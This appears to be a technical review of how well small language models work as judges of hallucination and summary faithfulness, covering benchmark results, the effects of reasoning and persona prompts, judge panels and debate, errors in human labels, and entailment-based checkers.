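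A judge that ranks summaries well can still give inaccurate absolute scores. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had the second-highest average correlation, but its mean squared error of 2.365 corresponds to a typical error of 1.5 points on the five-point scale. Qwen3-4B ranked summaries less well but had a typical error of 1.1 points. At the cut-off of 4, Qwen3-4B matched the experts' label on 72.7% of ratings, compared with 64.4% for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The smaller model would therefore be better for counting unfaithful summaries, at least with this prompt and cut-off.

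Judges that were better at grading answers with an answer key were usually better on SummEval too, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 16 judges. But the answer-key test can't replace a test on summaries, because it can overrate weaker judges. Llama-3.2-3B graded about 80% of answers correctly, but its ratings of summaries had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings.

The ranking changed again on MT-Bench, where judges scored the overall quality of 80 conversations. Phi-4 fell to ninth place with a correlation of 0.215, and Phi-4-Reasoning came first with 0.570. These correlations measure agreement with two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, so they don't show which judge agreed better with people.

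### When does long reasoning help?

Laddha and colleagues tested 13 judges with both ten-token verdicts and long replies. On maths, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with ten-token verdicts, while on general reasoning, 8 were more accurate with long replies. They think the difference comes from the tasks, since checking that two numbers match takes little thought, while interpreting an ambiguous sentence takes several steps.

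Reasoning can make a small judge less accurate. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, and from 91.3% to 79.5% on harder competition problems. The new errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result. The model followed the working, judged it plausible and accepted the answer, although the prompt included the correct answer and an instruction to look only at the final answer.

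Reasoning can also help a lot. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. However, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 scored about 94% when limited to ten tokens, so the short limit was a problem only for some judges. Besides length, the two conditions differed in their prompts, and the Qwen3 judges picked tokens at random only when reasoning.

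There is no direct comparison for faithfulness, because every judge had the long limit on SummEval. The closest substitute is to compare the Phi-4 models with versions trained to reason at length. Phi-4-Reasoning had a lower correlation for faithfulness than Phi-4 (0.486 against 0.555) and almost the same kappa. In the smaller pair, the reasoning version had a higher correlation (0.402 against 0.342) and a higher kappa (0.413 against 0.244). Reasoning therefore seems to have helped only the weaker judge, though two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

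### Telling a judge to be strict or lenient

Developers often give a judge a role, such as a demanding reviewer. Laddha and colleagues tested five judges with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, adding one of six such roles to the start of the marking prompt. The lenient role was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, and the strict one was a highly critical academic who lowers the score when in doubt.

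With ten-token verdicts, the lenient role reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points, from 86.8% to 76.6%. The model began to accept wrong answers with plausible working. Qwen3-14B lost 0.1 points in the same role. Across all six roles, accuracy varied by 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 points for Phi-4.

The strict role lowered accuracy most when Phi-4-mini was allowed to reason, from 87.6% to 75.7%, as the judge's reasoning led it to reject correct answers. A third role, a safety auditor who looks for hallucinations and unsupported claims, lowered the same judge's accuracy by 4 points. With ten-token verdicts, Phi-4-mini lost less than 2 points in any role.

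Giving a judge a role can also make it more accurate. All six roles raised Qwen3-4B's ten-token accuracy, from 87.6% to between 88.4% and 89.7%. Lenient and strict roles both helped, so the content of the instruction probably wasn't the reason.

These tests had a clear right answer in the prompt, which makes Llama's fall striking but limits what we can infer from it about summaries. The instruction to "give partial credit" conflicts with a task that allows only "correct" or "incorrect", and Llama seems to have responded by lowering its standard for "correct". A request for leniency makes more sense in a faithfulness prompt, where it might lead even a strong judge to pass more unsupported statements.

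### Why three judges were hardly better than one

Laddha and colleagues also formed every three-judge panel from their five best judges and took the majority verdict. The best panel (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone, or a net gain of about 39 verdicts out of 64,824. The worst panel scored 88.82%.

Voting works when judges make different mistakes, because two correct judges can outvote a wrong one. Let ε be the judges' average error rate, K the number of judges and c the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The share of the panel that is wrong varies from item to item, with

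variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

Three judges have a third of the variance of one if their errors are independent (c = 0), but a panel is no better than a single judge if they always err together (c = 1), because K cancels out.

The three judges in the best panel had an average error rate of 10.7%. If their errors were independent, at least two of them would be wrong on an item with probability

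3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3.2%

which would give the panel an accuracy of about 97%. Its actual error rate was 10.4%. As a simple model, suppose the judges are right or wrong together on a share c of items and independent on the rest. The panel's error rate is then c × 10.7% + (1 − c) × 3.2%, and a c of about 0.95 produces the observed result. Putting 0.95 into the formula leaves the panel with 97% of the variance of one judge.

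The judges may make such similar errors because the same answers are hard to judge, or because two of the three judges come from the Phi-4 family. Mistakes in the answer key would also count as errors shared by all good judges, and voting could not remove them. A panel with more varied errors might gain more from voting, but choosing one requires labelled examples that show where each judge goes wrong.

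Debate between judges did worse than the best judge working alone. Three judges gave their verdicts, read one another's arguments and revised their answers for up to five rounds, stopping when they agreed. If they never agreed, the majority decided. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, run at different temperatures, reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. A mixed group of Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B reached 84.5%, slightly above its members' average but 3.3 points below its best member.

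When the three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, wrong arguments led a correct judge to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges little to examine, so a judge that argues confidently can persuade them without adding any evidence.

By contrast, Bi and colleagues found that small models with distinct reasoning profiles judged substantially better when they deliberated together. On competition maths, groups of smaller models did about as well as larger counterparts and sometimes better. These judges had no reference answer, so discussion could supply steps that a single judge had missed. Discussion had much less to add in the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, where the prompt already included the answer.

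### Spotting false facts from memory

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested hallucination detection directly in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, includes Wikipedia passages and question-answer texts in English and Chinese. Large language models inserted errors such as a wrong date, a wrong person or an invented detail, and the judge had to find them without a source document. One error changed an Israeli music duo's nationality to Norwegian, and a subtler one changed a chart run from 29 weeks to 28.

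A second part of the benchmark contains records of AI agents at work, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its calls to software tools and their results. The evidence is in the record itself. In one example, a database returned an ID number of 5 and the agent reported it as 8. The table shows accuracy for both parts, with two larger models for comparison. Judges could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a judge that always did so would score 50%.

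| Judge | Facts, English | Facts, Chinese | Agent records, English | Agent records, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1% | 57.5% | 67.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 63.1% | 70.3% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |

On facts, the small judges did barely better than answering "uncertain" every time. Qwen3-235B scored only a few points higher than Qwen3-14B, and Gemini scored far higher than both. On the English agent records, the two small Qwen3 judges came within 6 points of Gemini. This fits the idea that small judges lack stored knowledge more than they lack the ability to compare texts. However, Llama-3.1-8B was close to chance on both parts, and most judges were close to chance on the Chinese records.

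The agent results are also a weaker guide to how well models judge errors that occur naturally. Qiu and colleagues compared the accuracy of 14 models on HaluCheck, which uses artificial errors, with their accuracy on hallucinations that language models had produced unprompted. The correlation was 0.95 for English facts, so the artificial errors were a good substitute there, but only 0.17 for English agent records.

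People checked the labels on 100 sampled items from each subset. They accepted the labels on all the sampled fact items and on 95% to 99% of the sampled agent items. Checking labels was easier than looking for errors from scratch, because they knew where each error was supposed to be.

Small judges also struggled to locate and correct specific errors. When they flagged a passage, they had to copy out the false words and correct them. Qwen3-8B scored 25 out of 100 and Qwen3-14B scored 22 for locating errors in English, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. They corrected only 15% and 21%, respectively, of the errors they had located. When a judge flags a text but can't identify the error, a human reviewer still has to find and correct it.

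The judges differed in how they handled descriptions of people and places that don't exist. Qwen3-8B flagged about 95% of the English descriptions, compared with its 53.8% on real subjects, but every description in this part is fabricated, so flagging every text would have earned a perfect score. Qwen3-14B flagged 43% and answered "uncertain" on another 55%. "Uncertain" is the more appropriate answer when a judge has no information about the subject, and the judge would probably give the same answer about an obscure real person.

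Five Qwen3 models detected false facts better, on average, when they reasoned before answering. Giving them web search results generally helped more, as one would expect if missing knowledge was the main obstacle. Three of the five have more than 14 billion parameters, so the averages don't show how much either method helps a small judge. Weaker models gained more from search than stronger ones, but some still did worse with it than the top models did without it.

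### A judge that scored at chance

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations in the answers of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each of which answered 150 questions. In one, a separate language model judged what share of the claims in each answer had support. Cherif's description of the method doesn't give the judge's size, but all the language models ran on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which suggests the judge was small.

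The study measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judge gave correct answers slightly higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones, so Cherif reversed the scores before reporting an AUROC of 0.510.

The original AUROC was therefore 0.490. About 340 of the 600 answers contained hallucinations, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.024, so 0.490 is indistinguishable from chance. The judge gave nearly all answers similar scores. These scores contained almost no useful information, so "wrong direction" is a misleading description, and reversing them added none. For another method, which checked claims against retrieved evidence, the reversed scores had an AUROC of 0.454, so reversing them had made the result worse.

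Asking each small model to rate its confidence in its own claims worked best, scoring 0.688. That figure is hard to interpret because the three sets of questions had very different hallucination rates: 93% for TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 74% for questions from Google searches and 2.5% for school science. A method could do well on the combined set just by rating answers about misconceptions as more likely to be hallucinated than answers about school science.

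The labels came from automatic comparison with answer keys. This comparison can miss false statements that the key doesn't mention, so an answer with the right conclusion but an invented explanation might be labeled sound. A judge that checked every claim and flagged the explanation would then be scored as wrong. With only 50 questions per set and an imperfect key, the study is much better evidence that detection can fail on the output of very small models than it is for any ranking of methods.

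### Deliberately difficult summaries

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose 750 summaries by ten language models because popular automatic detectors disagreed about them, so the set has few obvious hallucinations or clearly faithful summaries. Human annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts.

The best detector, RAGAS running on GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. RAGAS breaks a text into separate claims before checking them. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged each summary as a whole, so splitting the text into claims raised its score by about 6 points. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 61.2% when judging whole summaries. GPT-4o is not a small model, o1-mini's size is undisclosed, and none of the general-purpose models that Bao and colleagues prompted as judges was an open model of known small size.

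All four OpenAI judges were less accurate when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o fell from 56.2% to 52.2% and o1-mini from 61.2% to 58.7%. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models may hallucinate while reasoning and reach wrong judgments as a result. The prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning came from different research groups, so other differences in wording could explain the drop.

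These results don't carry over to ordinary summaries. The benchmark's items were chosen because detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, disagreed on them, which guarantees that some detectors will be wrong. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark does show that a judge can do well on a typical collection and still be close to guessing on cases that are difficult for other tools. Those cases matter most to anyone who uses a judge as a second check after a simpler filter.

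### Which items do small judges handle well?

Small judges are most dependable when they can check a short answer against a reference. On GSM8K's school maths problems, seven judges, the smallest with 3.8 billion parameters, gave ten-token verdicts that matched the key more than 97% of the time. The judges of 8 billion parameters or more that did best overall were almost as accurate on the weaker model's answers as on the stronger model's, while Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy differed by 5 to 8 points between the two.

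In the study by Laddha and colleagues, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted. About 32% of all answers were wrong according to the key, so Phi-4 must have accepted roughly a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected about 6% of the right ones. Some of the wrongly rejected maths answers used unusual notation or an unfamiliar method. A judge with an overall accuracy of 90% can therefore still accept 20% of wrong answers, although mistakes in the key would make the true share lower.

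Given a source document, judges with about 4 billion parameters or more can roughly rank summaries by faithfulness if they come from a strong model family. They are less suited to deciding whether a particular summary is faithful, especially if the error is an inference that goes slightly too far. In HaluCheck's agent records, the 14 models detected on average 84% of misread tool results and 82% of faulty tool calls, but only 73% of planning errors. Planning errors may be harder to detect because an unsupported assumption doesn't necessarily contradict anything in the record, as a misread tool result does.

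Small judges do worst on facts they have to recall, and using a somewhat larger model does not solve the problem. In HaluCheck, Qwen3-14B scored 4 or 5 points higher than Qwen3-8B but still below 60% in both languages.

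## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Human labels contain enough mistakes and debatable decisions to move a judge's measured accuracy by several percentage points in either direction. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score higher.

### One bad sentence in three

Most benchmarks define faithfulness strictly, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one fails under this rule, but an annotator who goes by overall impression might well pass it. Benchmarks often record only one label per summary, so readers can't tell from the label which rule the annotators followed.

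Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this indirectly in *Averaging Bias*. Five open-weight judges, four of them small, labelled each sentence separately in four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN contains the news summaries from LLM-AggreFact, and AggreFact-Other contains texts from the rest of that collection. DiverSumm has longer summaries of reports, papers and meetings, and HaluEval has 20,000 news summaries. The table shows how closely the minimum, then the mean, of each judge's sentence labels correlated with the benchmark's label for the whole text. The last column shows how often each judge mislabelled a sentence, from its best benchmark to its worst.

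| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval | Sentence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.134–0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.133–0.214 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.100–0.143 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.159–0.286 |
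| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 | 0.159–0.244 |

The mean matched the labels better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other two datasets. Zhang, Feng and Zhou call this tendency averaging bias.

The argument depends on the judges' error rates. With a perfect judge and strict annotators, the minimum would always equal the human label, and the mean would correlate less well. But a judge's mistakes hurt the minimum more than the mean. A judge that mislabels 20% of sentences will label every sentence correctly in an accurate three-sentence summary only 51% of the time (0.8³). A single mistake drops the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. With enough such mistakes, the mean would correlate better with the human labels even if the annotators were strict.

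Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated that this would happen at an error rate of 0.175 for AggreFact-CNN and 0.322 for AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, the minimum should win at any error rate below 0.5. They then labelled the sentences of 25 random summaries per benchmark without seeing the judges' labels. Every judge's estimated error rate was below the threshold. The highest was 0.286, for Llama-3.1-8B on AggreFact-Other. But the samples were small, and the 95% interval extends past the threshold for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. The proof also assumes that judges err equally often on supported and unsupported sentences, but the prompt told the judges to reject a sentence when in doubt.

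The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least informative about annotators. HaluEval counts the news site's own summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones, so nobody labelled the summaries by reading them. In the AggreFact-Other sample, 54% of the sentences were fragments or unclear, which left 28 usable sentences. Only 4% of the AggreFact-Other texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and a perfect judge's minimum and mean sentence scores differ only on mixed texts. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, passing a text if any sentence is supported matched the labels better than the mean did, though annotators are unlikely to have used that rule.

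On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the minimum and the mean did about equally well for most judges. This doesn't show that the labels are strict, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

Annotators who apply the strict rule but overlook errors would produce a similar pattern. Suppose 80% of the sentences in three-sentence summaries are supported, and a strict annotator overlooks half of the unsupported ones. The annotator's labels would then have a correlation of 0.62 with the minimum of a perfect judge's sentence scores and 0.63 with their mean. This must explain some of the labels in AggreFact-CNN, because about 300 of its 1,017 summaries come from a dataset whose annotators marked individual wrong words, and a summary with even one mark counted as unfaithful.

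### Errors in summaries that people had passed

Zhang, Feng and Zhou also looked for labelling errors directly. For each benchmark, they checked the source for up to 25 summaries that were labelled faithful but had a sentence flagged by all five judges.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
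| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors are serious. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, while the article said the manager was six games from winning the title. Others are leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, which an annotator could reasonably have ignored. The 2% for AggreFact-CNN suggests that few of its summaries labeled faithful contain an error obvious enough for all five judges to catch, though subtler errors could remain.

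The same pattern appeared within sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou split about 10,000 labelled sentences from two other datasets into claims, roughly five per sentence. The mean claim score beat the minimum for every judge on both datasets. People had passed one sentence that cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. But people confirmed only 9 of the 20 cases they reviewed, and the study didn't measure the judges' error rates on individual claims, so judge errors could explain more of this result.

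Annotators can easily miss small errors when the source is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the sources in its benchmark average 9,300 characters. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined a refined set of RAGTruth labels that differs from the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of those, the original annotators had marked no hallucination. The most common additions were labels for generalisations that went beyond the source (39%) and errors in numbers or logic (25%).

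### What counts as supported?

Careful annotators can also disagree because the labeling rules don't settle a case. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an article that says Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner receives a green jacket, so to them the article supports the summary, but other readers will find no mention of a Masters win in the article.

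Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences, with a separate category for those that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. About 9% fell into this category, and about 15% were unfaithful. With only two labels, annotators would have to count that 9% as either faithful or unfaithful, so the unfaithful share could be 15% or 24% depending on their instructions. Fewer than 1% of sentences had ambiguous wording. In one case, Turkey said that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its" airspace, which became Syria's airspace in the summary.

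The documents came from FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' collection of deliberately difficult summaries, so ordinary summaries may contain fewer such cases. Two annotators labeled each sentence and five language models provided a check, but an outside reader later corrected dozens of errors in the labels.

### Relabelling 14 benchmarks

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched for bad labels in a sample from 14 fact-checking datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Filtering out statements that were impossible or trivially easy to verify left 1,749 items, each with a document, a statement and a label.

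Four large models judged every item and explained their verdicts. When a verdict contradicted the label, another model checked the explanation for completeness, logic and sound reasoning. Two human annotators then reviewed the 344 items that passed all three checks, deciding whether the explanation was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

| Outcome | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
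| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The most common source of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by vague wording (30%), outside knowledge (20%) and the precision of numbers (10%). Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items into a separate set, GrayFacts, leaving a test set called ClearFacts. They warn against applying the combined 16% to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items, and people checked only a fifth of them.

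The corrections changed the ranking of the models. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. MiniCheck-7B is a small model trained for fact-checking, and the others are general-purpose.

| Model | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
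| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3-70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

All the models scored higher after the corrections, but MiniCheck-7B gained less than the others and fell from second to fifth. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels had made it look better than larger and more capable models. The GrayFacts scores suggest another possible reason. Most are far below the 50 or so that random guessing would earn on a balanced set, because an item could enter GrayFacts only if a large language model had contradicted its label. Removing such items helps any model that resembles the four that flagged them, and MiniCheck-7B resembled those four least.

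### Adjudicating disputes on SummEval

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had people resolve disagreements between models and the original labels. The models were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hosted models of undisclosed size, so the results are not direct evidence about small judges. Both models judged all 1,600 SummEval summaries and 235 summaries from QAGS-C, another news dataset. A SummEval summary counted as faithful only if all three experts had given it the top score. If either model disagreed with a summary's label, the summary became a candidate for review. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 candidates from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

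When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the review. The SummEval figures after the review are estimates that assume the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

| Model and dataset | Original labels | After review |
|---|---|---|
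| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

Gemini gained more because it flagged more summaries, and the reviewers usually chose "hallucinated" when there was any sign of a problem. They chose it in 83% of the disputed cases on QAGS-C and 73% on SummEval. The share of summaries labelled as hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval.

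Seo and colleagues' corrections went in the opposite direction on AggreFact-CNN, which includes part of SummEval. The number of supported statements rose from 47 to 62, and the number of unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. GPT-4o, one of the four models that flagged items for Seo and colleagues, called most of the GrayFacts statements supported. A lenient model like this mainly exposes labels that are too strict, while one that readily calls statements unsupported, such as Gemini, mainly exposes labels that are too lenient.

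### Does using models to find label errors favour the models?

Reviewing only the items where a judge disagrees with the human label misses some wrong labels, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose 160 of 1,600 labels are wrong, a judge is wrong on 300 items, and the two kinds of error are independent. The judge and the label will then both be wrong on 30 items, and because they agree on those items, nobody will review them.

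| | Items | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the original label | 1,200 | 75.0% |
| Judge agrees with the label after a perfect review of the 400 disputes | 1,330 | 83.1% |
| Judge is actually right | 1,300 | 81.3% |

The review corrects 130 labels in the judge's favour but does not cover the 30 errors that the judge and the human labels share. Most of the resulting increase in the judge's score is justified, but the final score is still almost 2 points too high. Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

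The reviewers may also be influenced by seeing a model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions. Those who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them, and the model scored significantly higher against the resulting labels. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking facts against a source, so the effect on faithfulness labels may be smaller. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes, guarded against this influence by showing annotators the model's answer only after they had made a first judgment.

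Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a similar safeguard for faithfulness labels. They had four models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, label 160 items from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers then independently relabelled every item on which the models' combined verdict contradicted the original label, without seeing either one. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. When measured against the corrected labels, Llama 3 8B's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86, while that of a much smaller model trained on the datasets' original labels fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

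| Study | Items that people checked | What the reviewers saw | Did the flagging models get new scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and Zhou | Sentences flagged by all five judges, plus a random sample | Neither the original labels nor the judges' labels | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Disputes that passed three model checks | A model's reasoning | Yes, but not in the ranking |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Disputes | The original label and both models' reasons | Yes |
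| Nahum and colleagues | Disputes | Neither the original label nor the models' labels | Yes |

Atasoy and colleagues had the weakest safeguards. If their two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the original label and the two models each got a vote, so the two models decided the label whenever they agreed. This can have affected only a few cases, because the reviewers had agreed from the start on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval ones. Seo and colleagues excluded the models used for flagging from the ranking, but they kept o1, which comes from the same company as two of those models and may share their tendencies.

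The blind review by Nahum and colleagues is the best evidence that many of the label errors are real. The models' answers couldn't have influenced the reviewers, but checking only disputed labels still biases the results. Zhang, Feng and Zhou avoided that bias by labelling a random sample, but they used it to measure the judges' errors and didn't publish corrected benchmark scores.

### What a score of 75% means

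If a judge scores 75% and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 85%. It is 85% if the judge was right on every mislabelled item and 65% if it made the same mistake as the annotators every time. If the two kinds of error are independent, with s for the measured accuracy and e for the share of wrong labels, then

true accuracy = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

This gives 78% when 5% of the labels are wrong, 81% when 10% are wrong and 86% when 15% are wrong. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same problem in medicine, where tests look less accurate than they are if the expert readings used as the reference are unreliable. But assuming that the judge's errors are independent of the labelers' is optimistic for hallucinations, because a subtle error that people overlook is probably hard for a small judge to catch too.

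Balanced accuracy can be even more sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose a benchmark labels 10 of 100 summaries as hallucinated, but 3 of those 10 contain no hallucination. A perfect judge would pass those 3 and so appear to catch only 7 of 10 hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy would be 85%, although only 3% of the labels are wrong.

A score of 75% can also be close to how often experts agree on hard items. Before they discussed their differences, the two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues gave the same label to 76% of the items they reviewed. Most of those items were disputed, so experts would agree more often on a typical set.

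Differences of a few points between judges may reflect how the summaries were labeled more than how well the judges find errors. For example, if annotators marked summaries as accurate despite one inaccurate sentence, a strict judge loses points for flagging those summaries. A lenient judge with the same score may be worse at finding errors.

A developer can estimate a judge's true accuracy by having two people relabel a random sample of the items where the judge and the benchmark agree, and another of the items where they disagree. The reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the benchmark's label, and they need written instructions on how to treat outside knowledge. In the example of 1,600 items, the judge and the benchmark agree on 75%. The reviewers would find the judge right on 97.5% of the agreements and 32.5% of the disagreements, so its accuracy is 0.75 × 97.5% + 0.25 × 32.5%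 = 81.3%. With only 100 agreements in the sample, they would expect to find two or three items that the judge and the benchmark both got wrong, so the estimate would be uncertain by a few points.

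## How do small judges compare with entailment checkers?

A small model trained to check claims against a document usually outperforms a prompted judge of similar size. On about 3,000 claims about people, a checker with 770 million parameters scored almost 8 points above a prompted 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge and about 1 point below GPT-4o. Checkers do worse when the source is long or a claim takes several steps to verify. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B scored far higher than a general entailment model, although the rule for combining the entailment model's outputs explains much of the gap.

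### From entailment to a verdict on a whole text

An entailment checker treats the source as a premise and the text it is checking as a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard task of natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment. Roughly, a premise entails a hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true.

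Many entailment models choose between three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool" entails "Most of those voting backed the closure", contradicts "The vote was unanimous" and is neutral about "The pool opened in 1970". A claim is faithful only if the source supports it, and contradicted and neutral claims both lack that support, so *MiniCheck* uses only two labels, supported and unsupported.

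To see how a checker handles a whole text, take the summary of the Mill Lane pool from the judge prompt shown earlier.

1. Split the summary into claims. Here there are three: the council voted to close the pool in September, roof repairs would cost about 2 million pounds, and a public meeting will take place before the closure.
2. Split the source into passages, in this case its four sentences.
3. Compute the probability that each passage supports each claim, which takes 12 checks.
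4. Keep the highest probability for each claim, since one supporting passage is enough, and combine the claims into a score for the summary.

Suppose the checker returns these probabilities:

| Claim | Vote | Cost of repairs | Request for a meeting | No date set | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to close in September | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Repairs cost about 2 million | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
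| Meeting before the closure | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The mean of the last column is (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.67, so the summary passes with a cut-off of 0.5, but it fails if the minimum, 0.08, is used instead. The minimum follows the strict rule described earlier but is more sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of sound texts that contain ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

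HallDetect, a checker from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, also takes contradiction into account. A small language model splits the text into claims, and a 435-million-parameter entailment model compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping passages. These come from dividing the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. For each claim,

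claim score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

and for a text with n claims,

hallucination score = 1 − (product of the claim scores)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the text gets a hallucination score of 1. Suppose the sentence saying no date has been set gives the claim about the meeting a contradiction probability of 0.30. The claim then scores 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, so the summary gets a hallucination score of 1 whatever the other two claims score.

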